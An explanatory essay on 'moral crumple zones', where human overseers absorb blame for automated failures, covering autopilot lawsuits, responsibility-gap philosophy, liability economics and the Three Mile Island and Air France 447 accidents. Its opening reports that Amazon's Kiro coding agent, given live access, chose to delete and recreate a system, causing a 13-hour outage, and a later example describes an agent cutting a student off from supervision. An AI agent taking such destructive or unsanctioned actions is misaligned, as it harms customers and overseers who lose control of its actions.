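# Moral crumple zones under mandatory human-in-the-loop rules

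## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in the 2010s, naming it after the part of a car that folds up in a collision. Mandatory human-in-the-loop rules require a person, the overseer, to approve what an automated system does, supervise it with the power to step in, or answer for it afterwards. Legislators and companies apply these rules to aircraft, cars and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The concern is that the overseer may become a moral crumple zone.

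An outage in mid-December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, illustrates how this can happen. Engineers let the company's own AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which drew on four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to delete and recreate what it was working on, and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

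Both accounts can be true. Somebody gave the agent too much access, and the agent then used it to take drastic action. By calling this "user error", Amazon treated the first as the cause. Whether that was fair depends on facts the phrase omits, such as whether the user could have foreseen what the agent would do and who decided how much access an engineer could pass on to it.

### Elish's definition

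Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a case in which people misattribute responsibility for an action to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The human becomes a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology, or at any rate its reputation for working.

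The definition contains the word "misattributed", so calling an operator a moral crumple zone implies that the blame was misplaced. Justifying the term requires showing both that the operator was blamed and that the blame was out of proportion to their control, which takes evidence about the particular system.

### From autopilot lawsuits to a general idea

The idea grew out of a question about driverless cars. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, written for the New York research institute Data & Society, Elish and Hwang (2015) asked who would be responsible for a crash with no human driver, and looked for clues in how American courts and regulators had handled autopilots. Even as autopilots took over more of the flying, their designers mostly did not take on more of the liability.

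In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court attributed the crash to the pilot, who had not switched on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that the crew had turned the autopilot off by accident because its switch had no guard. The suit against the autopilot's maker failed because the equipment manual warned of this danger, and the court treated the warning as a kind of guard.

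Some cases went the other way. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunction threw the plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, and an appeal court put the burden on the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer. Elish and Hwang concede that the early cases are mixed. They base their broader claim on federal regulation, which makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft, and on aviation lawyers' statements to them that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers.

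These few cases are suggestive, but they are not a systematic count. A crash usually destroys the evidence that could prove a defect, which, as the two authors mention, explains some of the pattern. The early defendants were typically airlines, so the pilots whom investigators faulted were often not the ones sued. The study is better evidence that "pilot error" was a convenient label than that pilots were held personally liable.

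Elish and Hwang called the pilot a "liability sponge". By the summer of 2015, Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* was using "liability sponges" alongside "moral crumple zones". Elish presented a draft under the second name at We Robot, a law and technology conference, in April 2016. The University of Miami School of Law's notice for that talk, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, describes the human as becoming, "accidentally or intentionally", a component that "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. This wording is contradictory, because a component can't be intended to do something by accident. By 2019 Elish had dropped the word "intended", so the later wording doesn't require anyone to have planned for the human to bear the brunt.

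### What Elish leaves open

Elish limits her analysis to how the public perceives blame, mostly in the United States, and sets aside theories of legal liability. She draws on accident reports and news coverage of a few famous failures, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She chose these cases because they illustrate her point. She also suggests two ways that perception could affect legal outcomes. Press accounts and official reports may shape how courts and regulators see a case, and people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights. Both are plausible, but she doesn't test either.

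Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not. The technicians escaped blame. The New York Times used the phrase "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons for this. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong except when patients reported pain.

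The second reason suggests a problem for oversight rules. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to fix it, and they were blamed, while the technicians who could see nothing were not. If that holds more widely, giving overseers a screen and a stop button could expose them to blame faster than it gives them real power over the outcome. A comparison of so few accidents can't establish this, but it is a reason to examine closely what a rule actually gives the overseer.

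### Four words that people run together

Blame, legal liability, responsibility and accountability often go together, and in simple cases they can be treated as one. In 1969 a New Jersey driver named Milton Packin fought a speeding ticket by arguing that his cruise control had been driving. The judge rejected the argument. As Quartz noted, Packin had switched the device on and set the speed, so his control and his responsibility matched. He deserved the blame, was liable for the ticket, and had to answer for his driving in court.

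Automation pulls the four apart, so they need separate definitions:

- Blame is a judgement that other people pass on someone for a bad outcome. It needs no procedure and can settle within days.
- Legal liability is a consequence that a court or a statute attaches to someone. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, divides it, in Stanford CIS's *When your driverless car crashes, who will be responsible?*, into criminal liability (who gets convicted), quasi-criminal liability (who gets the speeding ticket) and civil liability (who pays for the harm). One party's liability rarely rules out another's.
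- Responsibility is what a person really bears for an outcome, given what he or she knew, chose and could control. The crowd and the court can both get it wrong.
- Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for conduct to someone who can impose consequences, in a way that can change the conduct. Elish takes up a word that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used for it in 1996, "answerability".

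Accountability differs from the others because it can work where nobody is at fault. A team that explains the causes of an outage to its managers and changes its practice as a result is accountable, whether or not anyone deserves blame. But the explanation has to include the real causes, and a disputed case at Amazon shows how one might be left out. Fortune (2026) reported that documents for one of the company's weekly operations meetings at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, which saw the documents, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, its cause had nothing to do with AI, and the company's systems had let a "user error" spread further than it should have. If Amazon is right, the deletion corrected a mistake, but if the first draft was right, the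 engineers who attended had to answer for the outages in a meeting that could not teach anyone about the tools' role in them.

### Scapegoats, liability sinks and responsibility gaps

Three neighbouring ideas overlap with the crumple zone, and an example of each keeps them apart.

- A scapegoat is someone whom others pick to take the blame: a minister dismisses a junior official for a policy that the minister chose.
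- A liability sink is a person on whom legal liability comes to rest although others had the power to prevent the harm: a court orders a doctor to pay for a fault in diagnostic software that her hospital required her to use and that she could not inspect.
- A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility: a trading program learns a damaging strategy that its makers could not have foreseen and its users could not have noticed.
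- A moral crumple zone is an overseer who absorbs the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled: Elish's recent example is the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A scapegoat is someone whom others choose to blame. Elish insists, in the journal article and earlier in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), that her term covers more than scapegoating, and her best argument concerns the certification of autopilots. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, and it counts as working correctly even when it fails or drops out, so long as the pilot has a specified time to take over. Federal Aviation Administration guidance from 2011 put that time at three seconds after the pilot recognises a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study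 behind either figure. If the autopilot hands over within the rules and the plane crashes anyway, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, and the pilot is the only part of the system left that could have failed. The pilot can therefore be blamed without anyone bearing them ill will.

A liability sink is similar to a moral crumple zone, but it concerns legal liability rather than moral blame. A person can be one without being the other. For example, the public may sympathize with a doctor who has to pay damages, and an operator condemned in the press may never be sued.

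The responsibility gap is easier to confuse with the crumple zone, because a crumple zone can hide a gap. Elish writes that operators may "absorb" responsibility when gaps in accountability open up in a complicated system. In most of her cases, though, a designer, manager or regulator also had a good deal of control, and the blame fell on the wrong party or on only one of several who deserved it. In a true gap, nobody can rightly be blamed, so punishing the overseer is even more arbitrary.

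### Three forms of mandatory rule

The first form requires a recorded human sign-off before any decision the system proposes takes effect. Tesla built a voluntary version into its cars in 2015, in which the driver had to press the turn signal before the car would carry out a lane change it had planned. Amazon adopted a version as company policy after the December outage, requiring peer review for access to live systems. The usual argument for such arrangements, as summarised in the Miami notice, is that human judgement will always be able to "trump" the automation.

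The second form requires that a person watch the system as it acts by itself and be able to intervene. American aviation rules took this form when they required that pilots be able to disengage or overpower an autopilot "to prevent it from interfering with their control of the airplane". The aim is again for the human to prevail if the two conflict, but here the human must first notice the conflict, often after hours without one.

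In the third form, the law names a person who answers for the system, whether or not that person touched it. The pilot in command of an American aircraft "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to", its operation. Elish accepts the reason for naming someone, which is that a machine cannot answer for itself in any way that serves justice or the public. She objects when the search for a human stops at the nearest one. The aviation rule at least gives the pilot authority along with responsibility, unlike a rule that names someone with no say over how the system works.

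The Quartz article gives a less flattering explanation, treating the human in the loop partly as reassurance for an anxious public, which a designer can provide with as little as a button marked "OK". It also argues that if responsibility must fall wholly on the driver or wholly on the machine, designers have an incentive to give the driver just enough control for a court to find the driver at fault. The article names no company that did so on purpose, and Tesla's turn signal could equally well reflect ordinary caution about immature software. But the incentive exists whatever the designers' motives, and a rule that requires a human without specifying what the human must be able to do leaves it in place.

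The human must have effective control, meaning the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. Without that control, a required check can become what a contributor to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, calls "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system". Elish advises regulators to ask whether the role a system gives its human operator is reasonable, according to MIT Technology Review. Her advice concerns the overseer's role, but accountability, as defined above, also requires that the overseer's answers reach the people who design, buy and configure the system, and that those people have some reason to act on them. When does a mandatory human-in-the-loop rule produce accountability, and when does it only provide someone to punish?

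## When blaming the overseer is fair, and when it prevents harm

Punishing an overseer can be justified because she deserves it or because the prospect of punishment makes overseers more careful. Either justification can hold without the other, since an overseer may deserve blame for a lapse that no threat would have prevented, and a threat may change the behaviour of someone who has done nothing wrong. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether punishment is deserved and economists about whether it prevents harm, but both arguments depend on how much the overseer could have changed the outcome.

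### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and understood what they were doing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) turns these conditions into a test. A responsible person must be able to affect the outcome, know enough about the decision she faces, and be able to choose any available course and follow it through. The ability to follow through matters a lot in workplaces. A loan reviewer may have a button that rejects the system's recommendation, but if her manager disciplines everyone who presses it, she has little real control. More than one party can pass the test, so if the overseer and the company that deployed the system could both have prevented a harm, both are responsible for it.

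Overseers fail the test in different ways, depending on the rule. Someone who must sign off each decision can always stop a bad one, but has no way to recognise it if the software shows her a recommendation and a score without the evidence behind them. Someone who watches a system that acts by itself may understand it well but have only two seconds to react. A named officer usually knows nothing about the particular decision that caused the harm. The officer controls, at most, the system as a whole, through choices such as which product the company buys and how many people check it. It would be fair to blame the officer for bad choices of that kind, but odd to do so for one wrong output among thousands.

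Overseers seem to judge themselves similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. These feelings are weak evidence of actual responsibility, since someone who could have intervened may prefer to feel uninvolved, but the paper's practical advice doesn't depend on them. When oversight is meant to prevent unethical outcomes, designers should help overseers understand the situation and give them real influence over it. When it is meant only to improve performance, organizations should still tell overseers what they are accountable for, so that they don't end up as scapegoats.

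### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can create cases where nobody meets the two conditions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer's manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Anyone who then starts the machine accepts responsibility for what it does within that description. If a candle burns down the user's house during normal use, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

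A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic and makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. There is also no bug to fix, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes nobody had enough control over the machine to be responsible. He thinks society has to deal with this gap, because giving up such machines is unrealistic.

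Matthias sees problems with having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, he writes that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He also thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than its operator or handles too much at once, as with a controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

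Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so the footnote's claim is too broad. A pathologist may need only a moment to confirm a cancer cell that would have taken an hour to find. But Matthias is right about the cases where checking is as hard as doing the work. Requiring human approval in those cases produces a signature without adding any control.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender, and asks who should be tried for the crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, and they don't control what it has learned since. The commanding officer ordered it into action but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier,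 who is independent enough that his commanders don't fully control him but not mature enough to be responsible. He believes that in a just war someone must be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that deploying such weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the punishment.

That officer would be a moral crumple zone. Sparrow thinks requiring human approval helps for a while, but he expects armies to drop it as combat becomes too fast for human reactions and enemies attack the communication links. Even before then, he argues, approval may not mean much. A fighter pilot who fires because software has labelled an icon as an enemy is relying on the software to identify the target, even though the pilot makes the final decision.

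Sparrow and Matthias differ on how unpredictable a system must be before its users stop being responsible for it. Artillery shells also land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the officer who fires them is responsible for the people they hit. He thinks a weapon differs from artillery in this respect only once it really chooses its own targets, and he leaves open what that involves. Matthias thinks it is enough that nobody can predict the particular error. He rejects overall error rates as an answer because a rate guarantees nothing about a single case. Rejecting them seems too strict, since surgeons and drivers take responsibility for risks that they know only as rates. An overseer who knows that a system errs in 1% of cases knows something morally important, and the harder question is whether she can use that knowledge.

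### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Many replies to the gap argument look for responsibility in an earlier decision. A drunk driver may have no real control over the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) surveys several such replies, including one that compares supervising a machine to managing people. Managers are responsible for subordinates without controlling everything they do, so a person who supervises a machine may be responsible for it in the same way. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

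For an overseer, the earlier decision is accepting the job. That makes her responsible if she knew what the job involved and could have refused it. A hospital's medical director who picks a diagnostic tool after studying its error rates is responsible for much of what follows. A nurse who is simply told that the software now needs her approval is not responsible on this ground.

Tracing also rarely stops at the overseer. Someone else bought the system, set the number of cases per hour and decided what the screen would show, usually with more information and freedom than she had. Danaher discusses an argument by the philosopher Di Nucci about a hospital whose managers let a machine make hard choices about allocating resources. The managers would have been responsible if they had made the choices themselves and something had gone wrong, and Di Nucci sees no reason why delegating should change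 that. Danaher disagrees about the hardest moral dilemmas, but for ordinary mistakes Di Nucci's point seems right. Tracing often does close the responsibility gap, and it mostly leads to people other than the overseer.

### Agreeing to answer for a machine

Another way to close the gap is for someone to volunteer to take the blame. A commander might agree before a mission to be blamed for whatever the weapons do, much as a patient accepts the known risks of an operation. But blame implies fault. If the commander did something wrong, he deserves blame whether or not he volunteered, and if he did nothing wrong, his agreement can't make him guilty. People can, however, agree to pay compensation for harm that is not their fault, as they do when they guarantee someone else's loan.

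Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, avoids the difficulty by separating the duty to answer for a harm from liability to blame. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, and the parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care. On Kiener's account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did everything the duty required.

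He argues that with an AI system, many people will meet this condition at once. In his example of a fatal crash by an autonomous vehicle, the people involved include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and the user. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. Kiener (2025) extends the idea in a book that also considers how people might deliberately take on responsibility. Volunteering for responsibility makes more sense than volunteering for blame, because a manager can promise to explain whatever the system does but can't promise to be guilty of it.

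*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. In its example, the head of a research group uses an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour and gradually cuts a student off from supervision by declining meetings. She saw none of these decisions as they happened, but she wrote the agent's instructions and could review what it did, so the student can demand an explanation from her. If her instructions and reviews were reasonable, she owes the student an explanation but deserves no blame. If she was careless, she may deserve blame as well. If the software failed to follow reasonable instructions, its provider must answer. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. They also acknowledge that written instructions and inspection records can become "oversight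 theatre", which satisfies a regulator while nobody is in control.

This is the most promising of the philosophical replies for overseers, because it gives a reason to name a person but not to punish them. But it assumes that the person had an earlier chance to take precautions. The head of the research group had one, but an employee who approves outputs from a system someone else configured may not have. She can explain what she saw and why she approved it, but whoever configured the system would have to explain why it produced that output.

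### Leaving some gaps open

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having when people face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide who got a ventilator. Whoever makes such a choice may feel guilty for years and may also become a scapegoat. A machine can decide without suffering, but the relief is lost if people then look for a human to blame. So he thinks people should sometimes delegate such a choice and accept the resulting gap.

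Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also considers the objection that companies will use machines to disguise their own decisions. Critics accuse Facebook of doing this after a scandal over antisemitic advertising, when it promised changes but denied responsibility, citing the complexity of its algorithms. As safeguards, he proposes open deliberation before anyone delegates a choice, and social insurance funds that compensate victims without holding an individual liable.

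Most of the failures that overseers are blamed for are mistakes that someone might have prevented, such as software missing a tumour, rather than tragic choices. The insurance fund is still a useful idea here, because it shows that victims can be compensated without finding a culprit. But if every company pays the same into the fund whatever its record, no company has a financial reason to prevent the next accident.

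### When a penalty makes an overseer careful

An overseer who considers only her own costs will review a decision carefully if the review costs her less than the penalties she can expect it to spare her. Suppose a system makes an error in 1% of its decisions, each error that gets past her costs $1 million, and a careful review costs her $70 in time and effort. A quick glance catches 10% of the errors.

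Suppose 10,000 decisions contain 100 errors, and an overseer who only glances at them misses 90. If a careful review catches 80% of the errors, it misses only 20 and so prevents 70 harms. It costs $700,000 in total, or $10,000 per harm prevented, so a penalty above $10,000 per missed error makes careful review worthwhile. If the errors are hard to spot and a careful review catches only 12%, it prevents two harms for the same $700,000, and the penalty must exceed $350,000 to make it worthwhile.

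| | Errors easy to spot | Errors hard to spot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors a glance catches | 10% | 10% |
| Share a careful review catches | 80% | 12% |
| Harms that care prevents in 10,000 decisions | 70 | 2 |
| Average harm that care prevents per decision | $7,000 | $200 |
| Penalty that makes care worthwhile | above $10,000 | above $350,000 |
| Errors a careful overseer still misses | 20 | 88 |

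Careful review is worth doing in both cases, since even the weaker version prevents $200 of harm for $70. But when errors are hard to spot, the penalty has to be enormous, and a perfectly careful overseer would still face it 88 times in 10,000 decisions. So the penalty is largest and least fair when the overseer has little effective control. Only experiments can establish how many errors real overseers catch, and therefore which case they are in.

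### Negligence

A court could avoid punishing careful people by penalising only careless ones, as the law of negligence tries to do. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies negligence to oversight through the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide what care was reasonable. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For a single precaution, P should count only the harm that the precaution would have prevented. A careful review costs $70 and prevents $7,000 or $200 of harm in the two cases, so an overseer who only glances is negligent in both.

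A claimant must normally also show that the carelessness caused the harm. Of the 90 errors that a glance lets through, a careful review would have stopped 70 when errors are easy to spot but only two when they are hard. A court that asks whether care would probably have prevented this particular harm should therefore find the careless overseer liable in the easy case but not in the hard one. This is fair to her, but it also means that negligence law gives overseers almost no reason to be careful when errors are hard to spot.

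Htin doubts that courts can apply the formula this cleanly to opaque systems. If a hospital uses software because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, a doctor can't practically verify its output. The burden of checking is effectively infinite, so under the formula the doctor isn't negligent. But when nobody can say what a reasonable check would have found, Htin expects courts to infer from the accident itself that someone must have been careless. A law that demands oversight nobody can reliably perform makes this worse, because overseers then breach their duty simply by doing the job. Social workers who use predictive software can face a similar trap. They may be blamed if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or if they follow it and it discriminates.

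Htin would move much of the duty to companies, on the principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A company that uses a system would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around human abilities. A well-designed sentencing tool, for instance, might require judges to enter their own reasoning before they see its risk score. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show that they had followed a recognised process for managing risk. These rules still depend on courts learning which precautions were available and what they cost, which companies usually know much better than courts do. Strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, avoids this problem because the company itself weighs the cost of precautions against the harm they would prevent.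 Htin prefers negligence because strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development.

### An officer with $200,000

Suppose next that the firm in the example could eliminate the errors by spending $5,000 a decision, and that its overseers still catch only 10% of them. If the firm must pay for the harm itself, it spends the $5,000, because otherwise it expects to lose $9,000 a decision from 90 harms of $1 million in every 10,000 decisions.

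Careful review is sometimes a better remedy than repairing the system. If it would catch 80% of the errors, the review and the remaining harm would together cost only $2,070 a decision, and the firm would do better to pay for careful reviewers. Below a catch rate of about 51%, the firm should repair the system instead. A firm that must pay for the harm has a reason to find out which remedy costs less, so making the firm liable can also produce careful overseers, provided that the firm can tell whether they are being careful.

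Suppose the law instead places the liability on a named officer with $200,000 in assets. When an error gets through, the officer loses everything and the victims are still $800,000 short. The firm has to pay the officer about $1,800 a decision for taking a 0.9% chance of losing $200,000. That is less than the $5,000 cost of the fix, so the firm doesn't make it, and the victims bear an average of $7,200 a decision. Lawyers and economists call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment-proof", and such an officer is a cheap liability sink for the firm. Threatening the officer may not produce careful reviews either, because when errors are hard to spot the penalty has to exceed $350,000, which is more than the officer has.

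The $1,800 figure is rough. It is too high for an officer who signs many decisions, because the first missed error, which comes after about 111 decisions on average, leaves nothing more to lose. It is too low for an officer who is risk-averse, or who could also lose a professional licence or go to prison. The firm would prefer the fix if the officer demanded more than $5,000 a decision, as someone would who treated a missed error as a personal loss of more than about $556,000. Criminal penalties might achieve that, but legislators would then be relying on severely punishing someone who may have had little control, which is the unfairness the philosophers object to.

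Companies can also be judgment-proof. A shell company with less than about $556,000 in assets would skip the fix for the same reason as a firm that lets an officer take the blame. Compulsory insurance for the full $1 million could solve this. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $9,000 a decision, and the firm could avoid most of that premium by spending $5,000 on the fix. Htin expects insurers to influence AI safety this way, partly because they collect accident data from many firms and can spot patterns that a single firm might miss or hide.

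### Reasons to name someone anyway

A defender of named officers can accept all of this arithmetic and still argue that an officer whose signature the law requires can do more than take money in exchange for risk. The officer can also refuse to sign until the firm makes the fix. If each decision earns the firm more than $5,000, making the fix costs it less than stopping. This works only if the officer knows about the errors and the fix, and the firm can't punish the refusal or find someone else who will sign for $1,800. Legislators can help by protecting officers who refuse and by limiting who qualifies for the job. Otherwise, a firm that runs mostly on AI and needs a human only for the signature has a strong incentive to choose a compliant one.

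Victims are also owed more than money. Sparrow writes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what the reasons were. Relatives can't learn this from an insurance fund, and a company's lawyers may prefer not to tell them. A named person can tell them if he or she has enough access to the system and its records to give a real explanation, but can do little more than apologise without that access.

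The remaining argument is that diffuse responsibility deters nobody. When a firm pays damages, the money comes from its shareholders, perhaps years after the manager who rejected the $5,000 fix collected a bonus for saving the money. A dozen managers may each assume that someone else is checking. Philosophers who find an abundance of responsibility face a version of this problem. Baum and colleagues argue that responsibility is not divided like a pie, so each person can be fully answerable, but they accept that someone still has to decide in what order to demand answers from them. Naming one person settles where to start, but it also concentrates the pressure on that person, which helps only if he or she has authority over the others.

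Opponents have to show instead that the overseer can't change much, that personal penalties can't approach the size of the harm, and that naming a person lets the firm off. Legislators decide whether the last is true. If the officer is liable for the first $200,000 and the firm for the rest, the firm pays the officer $1,800 a decision and expects to lose another $7,200 itself. The total is again $9,000, so the firm makes the fix. If the firm must also reimburse an officer who took reasonable care, the total stays the same. The officer still has to answer for an error that nobody in that position could have caught, but no longer loses a life's savings over it.

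## Accident investigations in nuclear power and aviation

The previous section assumed how many errors a careful overseer would catch. After a serious accident, investigators try to find out what the operators could see, how long they had and what they could have done differently. Nuclear power and aviation keep unusually full records of these investigations. Elish's two main examples, Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, come from these industries.

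### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial operation for three months when it overheated on 28 March 1979. Water in one set of pipes carried heat away from the reactor core. It passed that heat to water in a second set, which turned to steam and drove a turbine. Around 4 a.m., workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the second supply. The first pump stopped 36 seconds after the hour, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, and two seconds later the safety system had shut down the turbine. The automation was doing its job. Then several things went wrong:

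1. A relief valve opened to release pressure from the reactor, as its designers intended, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it.
2. A backup system started up but could not deliver its water, because a maintenance worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier.
3. The automatic safety system started emergency pumps to cool the reactor.
4. The operators, who believed that the reactor had too much water, switched those pumps off.

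For more than 16 hours the reactor lacked adequate cooling, and over a third of the core melted. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant.

The control room's displays help explain the operators' mistake. A panel light went out when the relief valve lost the power that had opened it, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from a connected tank, which stayed full. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The panel displayed the reactor's temperature and pressure, but they had to work out that the water was turning into steam at those values.

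The operators therefore had some elements of effective control but not others. They plainly had authority over the pumps, and hours in which to turn them back on, though Elish thinks they lacked authority as well as information. They did lack information, and the training to interpret what little they had. Their authority did harm because it allowed them to switch off a safety system that was working. Any rule that requires a human override carries this risk, since an overseer with poor information may stop the wrong thing.

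Newspapers were blaming the operators within two weeks. On 11 April the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story soon afterwards began with the operators' inability to tell what was happening in the reactor, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. That summer Time covered a report by staff of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission in an article titled *Human error is to blame*. John Kemeny, the mathematician who led President Carter's inquiry, recalled in MIT Technology Review that when his commission first met, four weeks after the accident, everyone was calling it a very simple case of operator error.

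The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, spread the blame more widely. Time reported that the company showed visitors a film that attributed the accident to "equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". The company had an interest in this version because it had to answer for its own employees' mistakes but could blame someone else for the equipment.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed that "inappropriate operator action" had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and then asked why the operators had acted that way. Their training had not prepared them for serious accidents, and the written procedures were so confusing that an operator could read them as instructions to do the wrong thing. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had noticed that operators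 at another plant had mistakenly turned off their emergency cooling. He warned that the same error could cause a very serious accident elsewhere and urged his company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none.

The commission attributed these failings to the utility, its suppliers and the regulator, and concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". Elish adds that the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and chose not to shut down the reactor. Roger Mattson, one of the regulator's directors, described to the commission the attitude behind many of these failings. He said engineers had thought of the operator as "a force for good" and had not considered that he could make an accident worse, so leaving him out of their safety calculations seemed cautious.

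Elish criticises the commission for writing that, but for "human failures", the accident would have been minor. This is a little unfair, because the commission had just explained that "people-related" problems included the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants. Physics Today reported at the time that the commission did not put the blame entirely on the operators. About seven months after the accident, then, the commission had officially corrected the story that the operators alone were to blame, but the popular version lasted much longer. Elish quotes a journalist who said in a 1999 television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. The commission had accepted this too, but did not consider it the fundamental cause.

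### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders almost two years later. Their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is the most detailed account of the crash.

The captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were flying the plane when, at 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs a reliable airspeed, so it disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevent the pilots from stalling the plane. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls raised it.

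The false speed readings lasted at most about a minute. By then the plane had climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and begun to stall. A synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and within seconds the plane was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute, with its wings at more than 40 degrees to the airflow.

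Then the warning stopped. The system rejects its measurements of the wings' angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without an angle it cannot sound the warning. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose up again, which silenced the warning. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

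This feature of the warning may not have affected the outcome, though it is the most striking detail of the crash. The investigators thought it was probably already too late to save the plane when the captain came back. The reason the co-pilots lost control in the first minute matters more.

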